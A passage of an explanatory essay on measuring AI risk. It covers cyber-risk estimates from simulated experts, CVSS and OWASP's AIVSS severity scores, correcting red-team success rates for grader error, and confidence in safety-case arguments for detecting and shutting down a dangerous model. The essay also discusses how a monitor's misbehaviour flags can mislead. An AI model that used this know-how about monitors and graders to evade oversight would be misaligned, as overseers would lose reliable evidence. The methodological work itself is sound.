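In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 increased the expected damage. The largest proportional increase was in phishing by amateurs. Murray and colleagues also estimated the damage if attackers had an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks, and found significantly higher risks. OpenAI has since judged that Astra meets its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so the second set of estimates is probably more relevant now.

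No single factor explained all the increases. To calculate each factor's share of an increase, Murray and colleagues divided the logarithm of the factor's growth by the logarithm of the total's growth. In the invented example above, the probability of success grew by a factor of 1.6 and the total by about 2.5, so the probability's share is log 1.6 / log 2.5, or about half. In the real models, the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, and the simulated experts gave reasons such as a higher risk of attracting the police.

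In two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts argued that the tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues also identify a flaw in the estimates. For quantities such as damage, they calculated the mean from the lowest value *a*, the most likely value *m* and the highest value *b* as (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6. Suppose the figures without AI are 10, 20 and 200, which gives a mean of 48. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value to 22 but narrows the range to 15 to 40, the mean halves to 24, even though the expert judged the attack slightly more damaging with AI.

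The simulated experts were also sometimes incoherent, estimating less risk from an AI that could solve a harder task than from one that could solve only easier tasks, even though their instructions said the first AI could do everything the second could. One human expert's estimate was a third of the figure for a world without AI help, apparently because the expert overlooked that figure. Either mistake could have gone unnoticed if the experts had given their ratings in words instead of numbers.

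The models also have large gaps. They assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities and leave out any improvement in defences, both of which could make the estimates too high. But experts find it hard to allow for very rare and very damaging attacks when they estimate an average, which could make the estimates too low. Murray and colleagues suggest modelling those extremes separately, since decision-makers may care more about the chance that damage exceeds some amount than about the average. They describe the results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

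They see more value in being able to locate disagreements. For the ransomware scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts predicted a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times larger. The two groups' probability estimates differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. The larger disagreements were about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage, where the simulated experts' figures were up to 70% lower. Someone trying to resolve the difference would therefore start by collecting better data on how many ransomware groups there are and what their attacks cost.

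## Severity scores in red-team reports and confidence scores from AI graders

Red-team exercises supply much of the evidence about what an AI model will do when someone tries to misuse it. The testers first write a rubric that describes what a response must contain to get each rating. A grader, either a person or another AI model, applies the rubric to every response. The testers report either the average rating or the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts rated at or above a threshold they choose.

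Suppose a grader rates 200 responses for harm from 1 to 10.

| Rating | Responses | Success rate if the threshold is the bottom of this band |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 150 | Every attempt would count |
| 4–6 | 30 | 25% |
| 7–8 | 12 | 10% |
| 9–10 | 8 | 4% |

The same responses give a success rate of 25%, 10% or 4%, depending on the threshold for success. Averaging the ratings avoids choosing a threshold but treats ranks as quantities. A success rate is an actual proportion, but readers need to know what it is a proportion of. If each attempt at a task independently succeeds 5% of the time, someone who makes ten attempts has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. A report could therefore give either 5% or 40% as the success rate for the same model.

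### How CVSS turns categories into a number

Security teams have scored the severity of software flaws for two decades, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international forum of security teams, maintains the system. Payment-card industry rules have required merchants to show that none of their systems has a vulnerability scoring 4.0 or more.

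Version 3, from 2015, is the clearest example of how an ad hoc score works. An assessor chooses a category for each of eight characteristics, and the system replaces seven of the categories with numbers.

| Characteristic | Values |
|---|---|
| Where the attacker must be | Any network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physically present 0.2 |
| Complexity of the attack | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
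| Privileges needed beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| Action needed from a user | None 0.85, some 0.62 |
| Loss of confidentiality, of integrity and of availability (three ratings) | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

The eighth characteristic is whether the attack can affect anything beyond the flawed component's own security authority. If it can't, and there is some loss, the score is the sum of two parts, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place:

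impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

exploitability = 8.22 × location × complexity × privileges × user action

*C*, *I* and *A* are the three loss ratings. If a simple attack over the internet needs no privileges or user action and causes total loss on all three counts, its impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87 and its exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The score is 9.8, which counts as "Critical". If a user has to click on something first, the score falls to 8.8, or "High".

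Parts of the formula resemble probability theory. Multiplying four probabilities gives the chance that four independent conditions all hold, and the expression in square brackets has the same form as the chance that at least one of three independent events occurs. But 0.56 isn't the probability of anything, and the formula adds impact to exploitability, whereas expected harm is likelihood multiplied by severity.

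### The dispute over the formula

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute criticised CVSS in a 2018 paper. According to TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*, they argued that too many organisations use the base score, which describes a flaw in general, to decide how much risk the flaw poses to them. *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*, a mailing-list post about the paper, lists the conversion of qualitative categories into numbers as its first criticism.

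The numbers assigned to ratings such as "low" can change which flaw scores as more severe. A simple local attack that needs low privileges and no user action scores 7.8 if it causes total losses. A simple internet attack that needs no privileges or user action but causes only "low" losses scores 7.3. If "low" counted as 0.30 instead of 0.22, which would still place it between "none" and "high", the second attack would score 8.2, more than the first.

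A follow-up paper, *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2019), called for a method that does not move from categories to calculations without justification. It argued that numbers are more useful when data exist and the people involved agree on how to measure, and that neither condition held in vulnerability management. It proposed short decision trees instead. A software developer answers a few questions about a flaw and arrives at one of four actions: defer the fix, schedule it, release it outside the normal cycle, or drop all other work to fix it.

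Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, confirm that the CVSS specification gives no reason for the equation's constants, or for a term raised to the 15th power that applies when an attack crosses a security boundary. They also explain that the group that maintains CVSS sorted some real vulnerabilities into severity levels, gave each level a target range of scores, and then hired mathematicians to find an equation that put the vulnerabilities in the right ranges. The resulting equation does this only approximately.

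The equation therefore summarises expert opinion, and Mell and colleagues tested how well it does so. Twelve experts from the group compared pairs of vulnerability types from 66 that cover 90% of the entries in the American national database. The researchers combined the answers by a voting procedure, then looked for the scores that agreed with the result and were as close as possible to the CVSS scores. The two sets differed by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most.

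This is good evidence that the equation reproduces its maintainers' judgments about severity, but not that those judgments match the damage attacks do, because the experts compared lists of categories, not the results of attacks. Assessors also have to choose the categories consistently. When 59 CVSS users rated some vulnerabilities a second time, 68% of the users gave different severity ratings.

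The study also undermines one of the critics' examples. Spring and colleagues took CVSS scores to be accurate to within half a point, so a score of 8.9 would be about 60% "High" and 40% "Critical". Mell and colleagues, who include Spring, point out that the half-point was the furthest that any of the hand-sorted vulnerabilities fell outside its target range, and does not measure the error in a score of 8.9.

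FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) specifies the current version, 4.0. It replaces the earlier equation with a table of scores based on experts' rankings of groups of vulnerabilities. This removes the equation's unexplained constants, but the scores still summarise opinions about severity.

### A vulnerability score that is a probability

FIRST also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). Its scores are probabilities that someone will exploit a given vulnerability within the next 30 days. A statistical model produces them from features of the vulnerability and records of past attacks, and FIRST updates them daily.

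Anyone with the attack records can check EPSS scores. If EPSS gives 1,000 vulnerabilities a 2% chance each of being exploited in the next month, attackers should exploit about 20 of them. If they exploit 60, the scores were too low. No such count could show that a CVSS score of 7.2 should have been 6.5. *CVSS: Ubiquitous and Broken* argues that CVSS scores have no correlation with exploitation in the wild. That is a fair objection to using them to measure risk, but a weaker one to using them to measure severity, since attackers may ignore a severe flaw.

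EPSS counts only detected attacks, covers attacks anywhere rather than on one company, and doesn't measure damage. Multiplying an EPSS probability by a CVSS score doesn't give expected harm, because CVSS scores only rank severity. EPSS also covers only flaws listed in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, which usually has no entry for a prompt that gets a model to break its rules. A version of EPSS for AI models would first need a shared record of which failures people go on to exploit.

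### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP, a software security non-profit, has built AIVSS, a scoring system for AI agents based on CVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current version to March 2026. AIVSS starts from the CVSS 4.0 score of a flaw and raises it according to how much freedom the agent has.

An assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors, such as autonomy, access to tools, long-term memory and the ability to modify itself. With *F* as the total,

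AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × *F*/10 × *T*] × *M*.

*T* is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if neither is known. *M* is 1 with weak or no mitigation, 0.83 with partial mitigation and 0.67 with strong mitigation. OWASP works through ten examples with *T* at 0.97 and *M* at 1, including these four.

| What happens | CVSS | *F* | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
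| An agent infects a company's internal systems | 9.4 (Critical) | 9.0 | 9.9 (Critical) |
| A water-treatment agent shuts off a city's supply | 6.9 (Medium) | 7.5 | 9.2 (Critical) |
| A publicity agent leaks company data | 5.8 (Medium) | 7.5 | 8.9 (High) |
| An assistant gives inaccurate answers after its goal shifts | 2.1 (Low) | 6.5 | 7.1 (High) |

The argument for the adjustment is that the same flaw can do more damage in an agent that acts without supervision. A rating of "Medium" does seem too low for a flaw that could leave a city without water. But the adjustment removes most of the differences between flaws' ratings. CVSS spreads the ten examples over all four severity bands, while AIVSS rates seven Critical and three High. Applied literally, the formula gives 9.7 to a flaw with a CVSS score of 0, meaning no impact, if the agent has the maximum score on every factor and someone has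 demonstrated the flaw.

Small judgments can also move a score into a different severity level. Raising one factor from 0.5 to 1 would take the data leak from 8.9 (High) to 9.1 (Critical). The shifted-goal example would score 4.7 instead of 7.1 if nobody had demonstrated it. Even strong mitigation can reduce a score by at most about a third. OWASP calls that limit provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their mitigations perform.

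OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are not interval data, and advises users not to average them and to read the band instead of the decimal. This is sound advice, but the formula itself adds and multiplies ranks. Without mitigation, and with everything divided by ten, the formula becomes *x* + *y* − *xy*, where *x* is the CVSS part and *y* the agent part. This is MYCIN's rule for combining two positive certainty factors. Heckerman gave that rule a probabilistic interpretation, but OWASP offers none for its formula. OWASP is also adapting Spring and colleagues' decision trees for AI agents, and these trees would avoid the arithmetic.

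### Correcting a success rate for the grader's mistakes

An attack success rate starts as a count, so its main problem is whether the grader counted correctly. A grader's sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless responses that it passes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the resulting relation:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

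The first term counts the harmful responses that the grader catches and the second counts its false alarms. Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the grader flagged 10% of the 200 responses, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The true rate of harmful responses is then (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.85, or about 5.9%. That means about 12 responses were harmful, and the grader caught about 11 of them. It also flagged about 9 of the 188 harmless ones, so nearly half of its 20 flags were false alarms.

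When harmful responses are rare, specificity matters far more than sensitivity. In the example, the true rate would be 2.4% if the specificity were 92% and 9.1% if it were 98%. Cutting the sensitivity from 90% to 80% would only raise the true rate from 5.9% to 6.7%. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 responses, the original grader would flag about 5% of responses, and 98% of those flags would be false. At such rates, it makes more sense for people to check every flag and a sample of the unflagged responses than to rely on the formula.

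*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates sensitivity and specificity from a set of responses that people have also labelled, then calculates a confidence interval for the corrected rate. The interval has to account for uncertainty in both those estimates and the observed rate. If people had labelled 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless responses, the 95% interval for the example would run from roughly 1% to 11%, mainly because there are only 200 test responses. If they had labelled only 100 harmless responses, the interval would include zero and reach about 13%.

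The formula can give a negative rate, such as −2.4% when a grader with 95% specificity flags only 3% of responses. The true rate might be close to zero, or the grader might raise fewer false alarms on these responses than on the labelled ones. The correction also treats human labels as the truth, so it can't remove errors in them.

### Comparing two models

If a grader is equally accurate on two models, its errors shrink the measured difference between them but don't reverse it. With the figures above, a real difference of 2 percentage points appears as 2 × 0.85 = 1.7 points.

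*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) shows what happens if the accuracy differs, using a grader with the same sensitivity and specificity that detects good answers instead of harmful ones. A new version of a system raises the true share of good answers from 63% to 65%. If the grader is three points less sensitive to the new version's good answers, the observed share instead falls by 0.25 points, and testing more responses wouldn't correct the error.

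OpenAI's comparison of higher-severity flags for Astra and its predecessor also depends on the monitor being equally accurate for both models. If the monitor made no false alarms but caught only half as large a share of Astra's misbehaviour, the flags would halve without any change in behaviour. False alarms could instead make an improvement look smaller than it was. With the grader in the example, a fall in the flagged rate from 10% to 5% would mean that the true rate had fallen from 5.9% to zero. Human labels for responses from both models would distinguish these cases.

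### Rewording and changes of scale

A grader that applies a rubric consistently should give the same rating to two responses that differ only in wording. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) tested four models as graders on a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries. A language model wrote variants of the responses that kept nearly the same meaning. The graders were generally fairly sensitive to these variants, but some were considerably more sensitive than others. They were old models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, so the size of the effect may differ in the graders developers use now.

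*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) defines a measure for graders that choose the better of two responses. It is the share of originally correct choices that become wrong when a tester adds superficial cues. If a grader gets 80 of 100 pairs right and the cues reverse 12 of those 80, the rate is 15%. The measure leaves out pairs that the grader got wrong at first, so a tester should report the original accuracy beside it.

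An auditor can test whether changing the scale changes how a grader orders responses by having it rate the same responses from 1 to 5 and from 1 to 10. The order should stay the same. If one response scores higher than another on the first scale but lower on the second, no increasing function can convert one set of scores into the other. Even if the order stays the same, the success rate may change, because a threshold of 7 on the ten-point scale may have no equivalent on the five-point scale.

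### The July 2026 coherence tests

AI graders can also state how confident they are in a verdict. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) tested whether language models' confidence is coherent. They used factual questions rather than grading tasks, but the same coherence rules apply to a grader's confidence.

They compared three ways of measuring a model's confidence. In the first, the model answers a question and then states the probability that its answer is correct. In the second, the model judges the answer true or false, and the measure is the probability it gives to the word "True" relative to "False". In the third, the model answers the same question 16 times, and the measure is the share of answers that agree.

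The main experiments used a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. Three of the tests check rules of probability:

- Confidence in all the different answers to a question should add up to 1. Matta and colleagues tested this on 1,500 short factual questions.
- For a question with two steps, confidence in the final answer should equal confidence in the first step multiplied by confidence in the second step given the first.
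- Confidence shouldn't fall when the model receives the correct answer to the first step, since the question has become easier.

They also measured whether confidence changed when they reworded a question, whether it matched accuracy, and whether it was higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. The table compares the first and third methods.

| Test | Stated confidence | Agreement among 16 answers |
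|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the total from 1 | 5.055 | 0, by construction |
| Average gap in the two-step product | 0.060 | 0.257 |
| Easier question got lower confidence | 4.9% of cases | 31.0% of cases |
| Average change after rewording | 0.025 | 0.163 |
| Calibration error (0 is best) | 0.778 | 0.251 |
| Chance that a correct answer ranks above a wrong one | 56% | 83% |

Stated confidence looks better on three of the tests only because the model nearly always gave values close to 1. The product of two such values is also close to 1, and rewording changes them little. In the first row, a distance of 5 means the confidences total about 6, which is equivalent to near-certainty in six incompatible answers to one question. The true-or-false method had much the same problem, with an average distance of 4.132.

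The 31% figure is less convincing as evidence of incoherence. Suppose a question asks where a film's director was born. A model is 95% sure that Smith directed the film and 95% sure that Smith was born in London, so it is about 90% confident in its answer. It then learns that the director was Jones, and it is only 50% sure where Jones was born. Its confidence is lower on the supposedly easier question because it was misinformed about the director, but its beliefs were coherent throughout. The two-step product test can flag the same model for the same reason. Matta and colleagues also acknowledge that agreement among answers measures belief only if a model's answers vary in proportion to its uncertainty.

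The test of totals has a smaller flaw. The model may never have produced the correct answer, so the total for the answers it did produce can properly be below 1. A small Llama model in the study had a calibration error of zero and a total that differed from the expected total by exactly 1, which is consistent with a model that correctly gave 0% to every answer. A missing correct answer does not justify totals far above 1.

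Matta and colleagues repeated the tests on nine other models, with 200 questions for each task. In the five models with results for the easier-question test, confidence fell in 14% to 40% of cases. Asking one Llama model to reason step by step cut its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212 and its gap in the two-step product from 0.244 to 0.144, but barely changed its sensitivity to rewording. All these models were far behind the best models of 2026, which did well in Potash's coherence tests.

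The study itself relied on an AI grader to decide whether two answers meant the same thing. Matta and colleagues cite audits that found such grouping about 94% accurate. When the grader wrongly separates matching answers, the model appears less sure than it is.

Testers could run similar coherence checks on a red-team grader. For example, if it gives a 90% probability that a response contains complete instructions for an attack, it should give at least 90% that the response contains any instructions for the attack. Testers would still need human labels to check its calibration.

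### What a red-team report has to publish

A CVSS score normally comes with a "vector", a short code listing the category chosen for each characteristic. Anyone can recalculate the score from it and see which choice to dispute. For outsiders to audit a red-team report in the same way, it needs to include:

- the rubric, the threshold and the number of responses at each rating, so that readers can apply a different threshold;
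- how the testers chose the tasks, how many attempts they made at each, and whether the success rate is per attempt or per task;
- the grader's exact version and instructions or, for human graders, how often two of them agreed;
- four counts from a human-labelled sample, for each model and type of harm: harmful responses flagged and missed, and harmless responses flagged and passed;
- the observed and corrected rates, with an interval that includes uncertainty about the grader;
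- the categories and formula behind any severity score;
- for any stated confidence, the exact claim it refers to and how often such claims have proved right.

For the example above, "10% of attacks succeeded" would become "20 of 200 attempts rated 7 or higher; corrected rate 5.9%, 95% interval about 1% to 11%". Testers can publish all of this without releasing any dangerous responses. Outsiders would still have to trust the human labels, so an independent reviewer should relabel a random sample of the responses under confidentiality and publish how often the two sets of labels agree.

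## How confidence passes from evidence to the top claim of a safety case

A red-team result supports one narrow claim, but a release decision depends on the top claim of the safety case. To connect the two, an assessor has to combine the confidence in many claims. If three claims have confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%, the confidence in the claim they support can be anywhere from 55% to 99.7%, depending on which rule the assessor uses to combine them.

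A safety case has the shape of a tree, in which each argument step links a parent claim to the subclaims below it. Barrett and colleagues expand one branch of their cyberattack example, the claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks. This is the claim that Feakins and colleagues criticised for resting directly on evidence. The invented argument that Barrett and colleagues supply is that the developer can detect a novel attack and take the model offline within seven days, and that an attack would do no more than $1 billion of damage in that time. Three subclaims support the seven-day limit:

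- Monitoring detects every novel cyberattack within one day.
- Staff update the safety case within five days of detecting an attack.
- The developer takes the model offline within one day of the top claim becoming false.

The three periods add up to seven days only if nobody pauses between the steps. Barrett and colleagues write this condition down as a side-claim, which states what must hold for an argument step to work. With the side-claim included, the step is deductive, so the parent claim must be true if everything below it is true.

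### Logic, then doubts, then numbers

The example follows Assurance 2.0, a method for building and assessing safety cases developed by Bloomfield and Rushby. Their paper *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) sets out three stages of assessment. Assessors first check that the argument is logically sound, meaning that each step is valid and the evidence is strong enough to accept the leaf claims as true. Next, they search for defeaters and resolve them. They calculate probabilities only after completing these two stages.

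Defeaters come in three kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as past cases in which attackers exploited a flaw for months before anyone noticed. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, such as staff knowing the date of an emergency drill in advance. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, a successful drill shows that engineers can take a model offline, but not that executives would let them if doing so cost the company money.

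Assurance 2.0 treats a claim, and every claim above it, as unsupported while a defeater affecting that claim remains open. Barrett and colleagues want people outside the company to help look for defeaters, because developers have a motive to find their own system safe. They cite an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of inadvertent launch.

They leave open whether refuting a defeater should raise confidence or only restore it. Coherence partly answers this, because confidence before an investigation has to equal the average of the possible confidences after it, weighted by their probabilities. If confirming a defeater would lower confidence, refuting it must raise confidence above its level when the investigation began. The raised confidence could still be lower than it was before anyone thought of the defeater.

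Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors accept a residual doubt if its risk is negligible, or if it is minor and there are few others like it. For example, ten unresolved warnings from a tool that checks software might be acceptable when a hundred would not be. Barrett and colleagues run into a circular problem with novel cyberattacks. The developer relies on monitoring because nobody can foresee the attacks, but accepting a doubt about the monitoring requires estimating the harm from those same attacks.

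### Scoring the evidence

The calculation starts with the leaf claims. For each one, an assessor estimates the probability that the claim is true given its evidence, then multiplies that probability by the confidence in any side-claim. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, the claim is that a program contains no unreachable code, and the evidence is a set of tests that exercised the code thoroughly. The side-claim might be that the testers measured the tests' coverage on the program that will run, not on its source code.

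A claim can be highly probable given the evidence even if the evidence barely raised its probability. Suppose an assessor is already 80% sure that a company would take a dangerous model offline within a day. The company then passes a drill. A company that would act in time passes the drill 95% of the time, and one that would delay in a real crisis passes 80% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, the probability rises only from 80% to about 83%.

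Bloomfield and Rushby therefore have assessors check how well the evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one before they use the probability. One measure is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the same ratio that Heckerman used to reinterpret MYCIN's certainty factors. For the drill, the ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, so the drill provides almost no support for the claim. Assurance 2.0 sets no minimum, so assessors have to decide what is enough.

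### The rules and their assumptions

Bloomfield and Rushby apply seven calculations to the same three subclaims, with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

| Rule | Calculation | Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | 0.55 | The parent needs every subclaim; nothing about how they are related |
| Product | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 0.612 | The parent needs every subclaim, and they are independent |
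| Conditional chain | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 | The parent needs every subclaim; each later figure takes the earlier subclaims as true |
| Average | (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80) / 3 | 0.85 | The subclaims cover separate and equal shares of the possible problems |
| Weighted average | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.80 | 0.865 | The subclaims cover separate shares of 50%, 30% and 20% |
| Largest | Highest of the three | 0.90 | Any one subclaim is enough, but the weaker ones add nothing to the strongest |
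| Product of doubts | 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 | 0.997 | Any one subclaim is enough, and they fail independently |

Uncertainty about how the subclaims are related explains only part of this range. If the parent claim needs all three, the conjunction rule puts the chance that they are all true between 55% and 80%, however they are related. If any one is enough, the chance that at least one is true is between 90% and 100%. These ranges don't overlap, so a cautious assumption about independence can't settle which one applies if the assessor hasn't decided whether the parent needs every subclaim or just one.

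Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend the sum-of-doubts and product rules for general use. They stopped because both rules give very low confidence figures for any large argument and barely reflect its structure. Under either rule, each extra claim with any doubt lowers the overall confidence, so a developer who states an assumption gets a worse score than one who leaves it out.

The product of doubts applies when subclaims support the same conclusion by different methods. If testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and automated code analysis gives 90%, the doubts are 5% and 10%. Their product is 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%.

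Multiplying the doubts is MYCIN's rule for combining two positive certainty factors, and it agrees with Bayes' theorem if the factors measure changes in belief. Bloomfield and Rushby's figures are probabilities, which already include the assessor's starting belief, so combining them this way can count that belief twice. Suppose the assessor began at 80%, and each piece of evidence alone would raise that to 95% or 90%. The starting odds are 4 to 1, and the likelihood ratios are 4.75 and 2.25. If the two methods err independently, multiplying these gives odds of 42.75 to 1, or 97.7%. The remaining doubt is 2.3%, more than four times the 0.5% that multiplying the doubts gives.

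Bloomfield and Rushby's treatment of the side-claim errs in the other direction. If the assessor is 90% confident that the two methods are diverse, they multiply 99.5% by 90% to get about 89.5%. That is lower than the 95% from testing alone, even though the second method also supported the claim. The multiplication assumes zero confidence in the parent claim if the side-claim is false. But testing would still justify about 95% in that case, so the total would be 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%. The product is therefore a safe lower bound, but it can be a poor estimate.

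The weighted average suits subclaims that each deal with a different part of the problem. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone, and 10% from everything else. Confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%, so the average weighted by share of risk is 54% + 28.5% + 8% = 90.5%.

This is the law of total probability, and it is correct if exactly one of the three situations will arise. The result is then the probability that the system copes with whichever one does. A safety case more often claims that a system copes with every hazard on a list. That claim implies each of the subclaims, so by the inclusion rule its probability cannot exceed that of the least probable subclaim, which is 80%. The doubts about the subclaims sum to 35%, so its probability is at least 65%. Averaging over the hazards would give 90.5%, which is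 incoherent for this claim because it exceeds 80%.

### Seven components and a shutdown

Barrett and colleagues worked before the newer rules existed, so they used the sum of doubts and the product rule. The seven-day claim has seven components that need a number: three leaf claims given their evidence, a side-claim for each, and the side-claim that nobody pauses between steps. If every component has the same confidence *p*, an overall confidence of 95% requires *p*⁷ = 0.95 under the product rule and 7(1 − *p*) = 0.05 under the sum of doubts. In both cases, *p* is about 99.3%.

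The rules agree because small doubts rarely coincide, so allowing for overlap changes the result little. The required level also rises with the size of the argument, and a case with 70 such components would need 99.93% for each. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify even 99.3% for claims about what executives or attackers will do. The probabilities they got from a panel of simulated experts for a related set of defeaters were far less precise than that.

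The sum of doubts and the product rule give more different results when the probabilities are lower. Barrett and colleagues assigned illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% to detection, revision and removal given the evidence. After allowing for the side-claims, these fell to 48%, 81% and 56%. The corresponding doubts of 52%, 19% and 44% add up to 115%, so the sum of doubts gives a confidence of 0%. The product rule gives 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56, or 21.8%.

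Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the product is exact here. The revision claim applies once someone has detected an attack, and the removal claim applies once the top claim has become false. The figures are therefore already conditional on the earlier steps, and multiplying them follows the chain rule, which doesn't require independence. Barrett and colleagues had worried that the same budget and staff might affect all three steps. Such a shared cause doesn't invalidate the calculation as long as the assessor accounted for it when estimating each conditional probability.

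The reply is right about the rule, with two reservations. First, the chain requires the probability that revision takes no more than five days given that detection took no more than one. An assessor who instead considered all detected attacks, including those that took months to find, may have estimated a slightly different probability. Second, the product is the probability that all three steps finish on schedule, but the parent claim can be true even if one step runs late. If detection took two days and revision took three, the developer could still meet the seven-day limit. So 21.8% is exact for the three subclaims together and a lower bound for the claim they support. The 0% was also only a lower bound, and reading it as an estimate would mean that the developer was certain to miss the deadline.

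### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, NASA, 2016) examined twelve methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related ways of representing evidence, and one used weighted averages. The methods' inventors had mostly supported them with a worked example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the answers stayed plausible. They found counterexamples to nine of the methods. Of the other three, two had no example they could reproduce, and the third had an example that wasn't suited to variation.

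Six methods could hide a serious weakness among many strengths. In one case, the argument covered 21 hazards, and the top claim scored 0.801. Graydon and Holloway then made the evidence for one hazard almost worthless, cutting its score from 0.80 to 0.05. The score for the top claim fell only to 0.765, which was still acceptable under the method. An engineer who relied on the method might never find out why the evidence for that hazard was so bad.

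Three methods were sensitive to how the analyst divided the hazards. When Graydon and Holloway merged 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, leaving the system and the evidence unchanged, the score dropped from 0.765 to 0.079.

Other counterexamples each applied to a single method. In one, cutting confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1% reduced confidence in the system's safety only from 90% to 86%. Another method scored a hazard log on whether a different person had checked it, whether there were attendance records for the workshops, and whether there was information about the staff's competence. A log produced by two engineers known to be incompetent could get the top score, because records of their incompetence counted as information about competence.

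A counterexample shows that a method can fail, but not how often it does. Graydon and Holloway accept that a method might still be accurate in most ordinary cases, but say its proponents would need to demonstrate this. They found little evidence that proponents had done so. In the main experiment, 31 master's students assessed short arguments, and the results matched the method's predictions to within roughly one step on a five-point scale. But the experimenters had used the same students' answers to set the method's parameters. Graydon and Holloway suggest checking whether different analysts get similar results for the same argument, whether equally good arguments for one system get similar scores, and whether systems with high scores have fewer accidents. Agreement between analysts would not be enough to show that a method is accurate, since they would also agree perfectly if the method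 always reported "medium" confidence.

### Whether checking the logic first is enough

Bloomfield and Rushby think their method escapes these counterexamples because nobody calculates anything until the argument has passed the logical check. If a subclaim had almost no support, or a list of hazards was almost certainly incomplete, assessors would not accept it and the assessment would stop there.

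This deals with the extreme cases, but it works less well for claims that pass but are weaker than the rest. Suppose an argument has 19 subclaims at 99% and one at 80%, and the assessors accept them all. The average is 98%, but if the parent claim depends on every subclaim, its probability can't be above 80%. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that the numbers help reviewers notice a subclaim that is true but less certain than its neighbours. That is a good reason to publish the confidence in each subclaim, but a reader who sees only the average won't notice the weak one.

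Checking each claim separately also doesn't limit how doubts add up. If assessors accept any claim that reaches 95% confidence, an argument that needs 20 independent claims can pass even when the probability that all of them are true is only 36%. Accepting a claim as true also implicitly requires a confidence threshold. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's own order of work, the shutdown argument should never have reached the calculation stage, because nobody would accept a detection claim as true at 48% confidence. Their 21.8% figure helps explain the conditional chain, but the argument should have been sent back for repair.

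They also discuss an example about splitting claims, which they attribute to Graydon and Holloway. Two subclaims have confidences of 95% and 50%, so the average is 72.5%. Replacing the first with ten smaller subclaims, each also at 95%, raises the average to (10 × 95% + 50%) / 11, or 90.9%, even though nothing about the system has changed.

Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived. They point out that if someone divided one test campaign into ten, each part would justify less confidence than the whole, so the average would not rise sharply. That is true of evidence, but the example concerns claims. If the first subclaim is that the system handles a hazard in all its forms, it implies that the system handles each form. By the inclusion rule, confidence in each of the ten narrower claims must then be at least 95%.

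Their own weighted average handles this better. If the first subclaim covers half of the possible problems, each of its ten parts should get a weight of 5%. The total then stays at 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 50% = 72.5%, however finely the subclaim is divided. The jump to 90.9% comes entirely from giving each part the same weight as the original subclaim. If the parent claim is true only when every subclaim is true, its probability is at most 50% before and after the split, so neither average is coherent.

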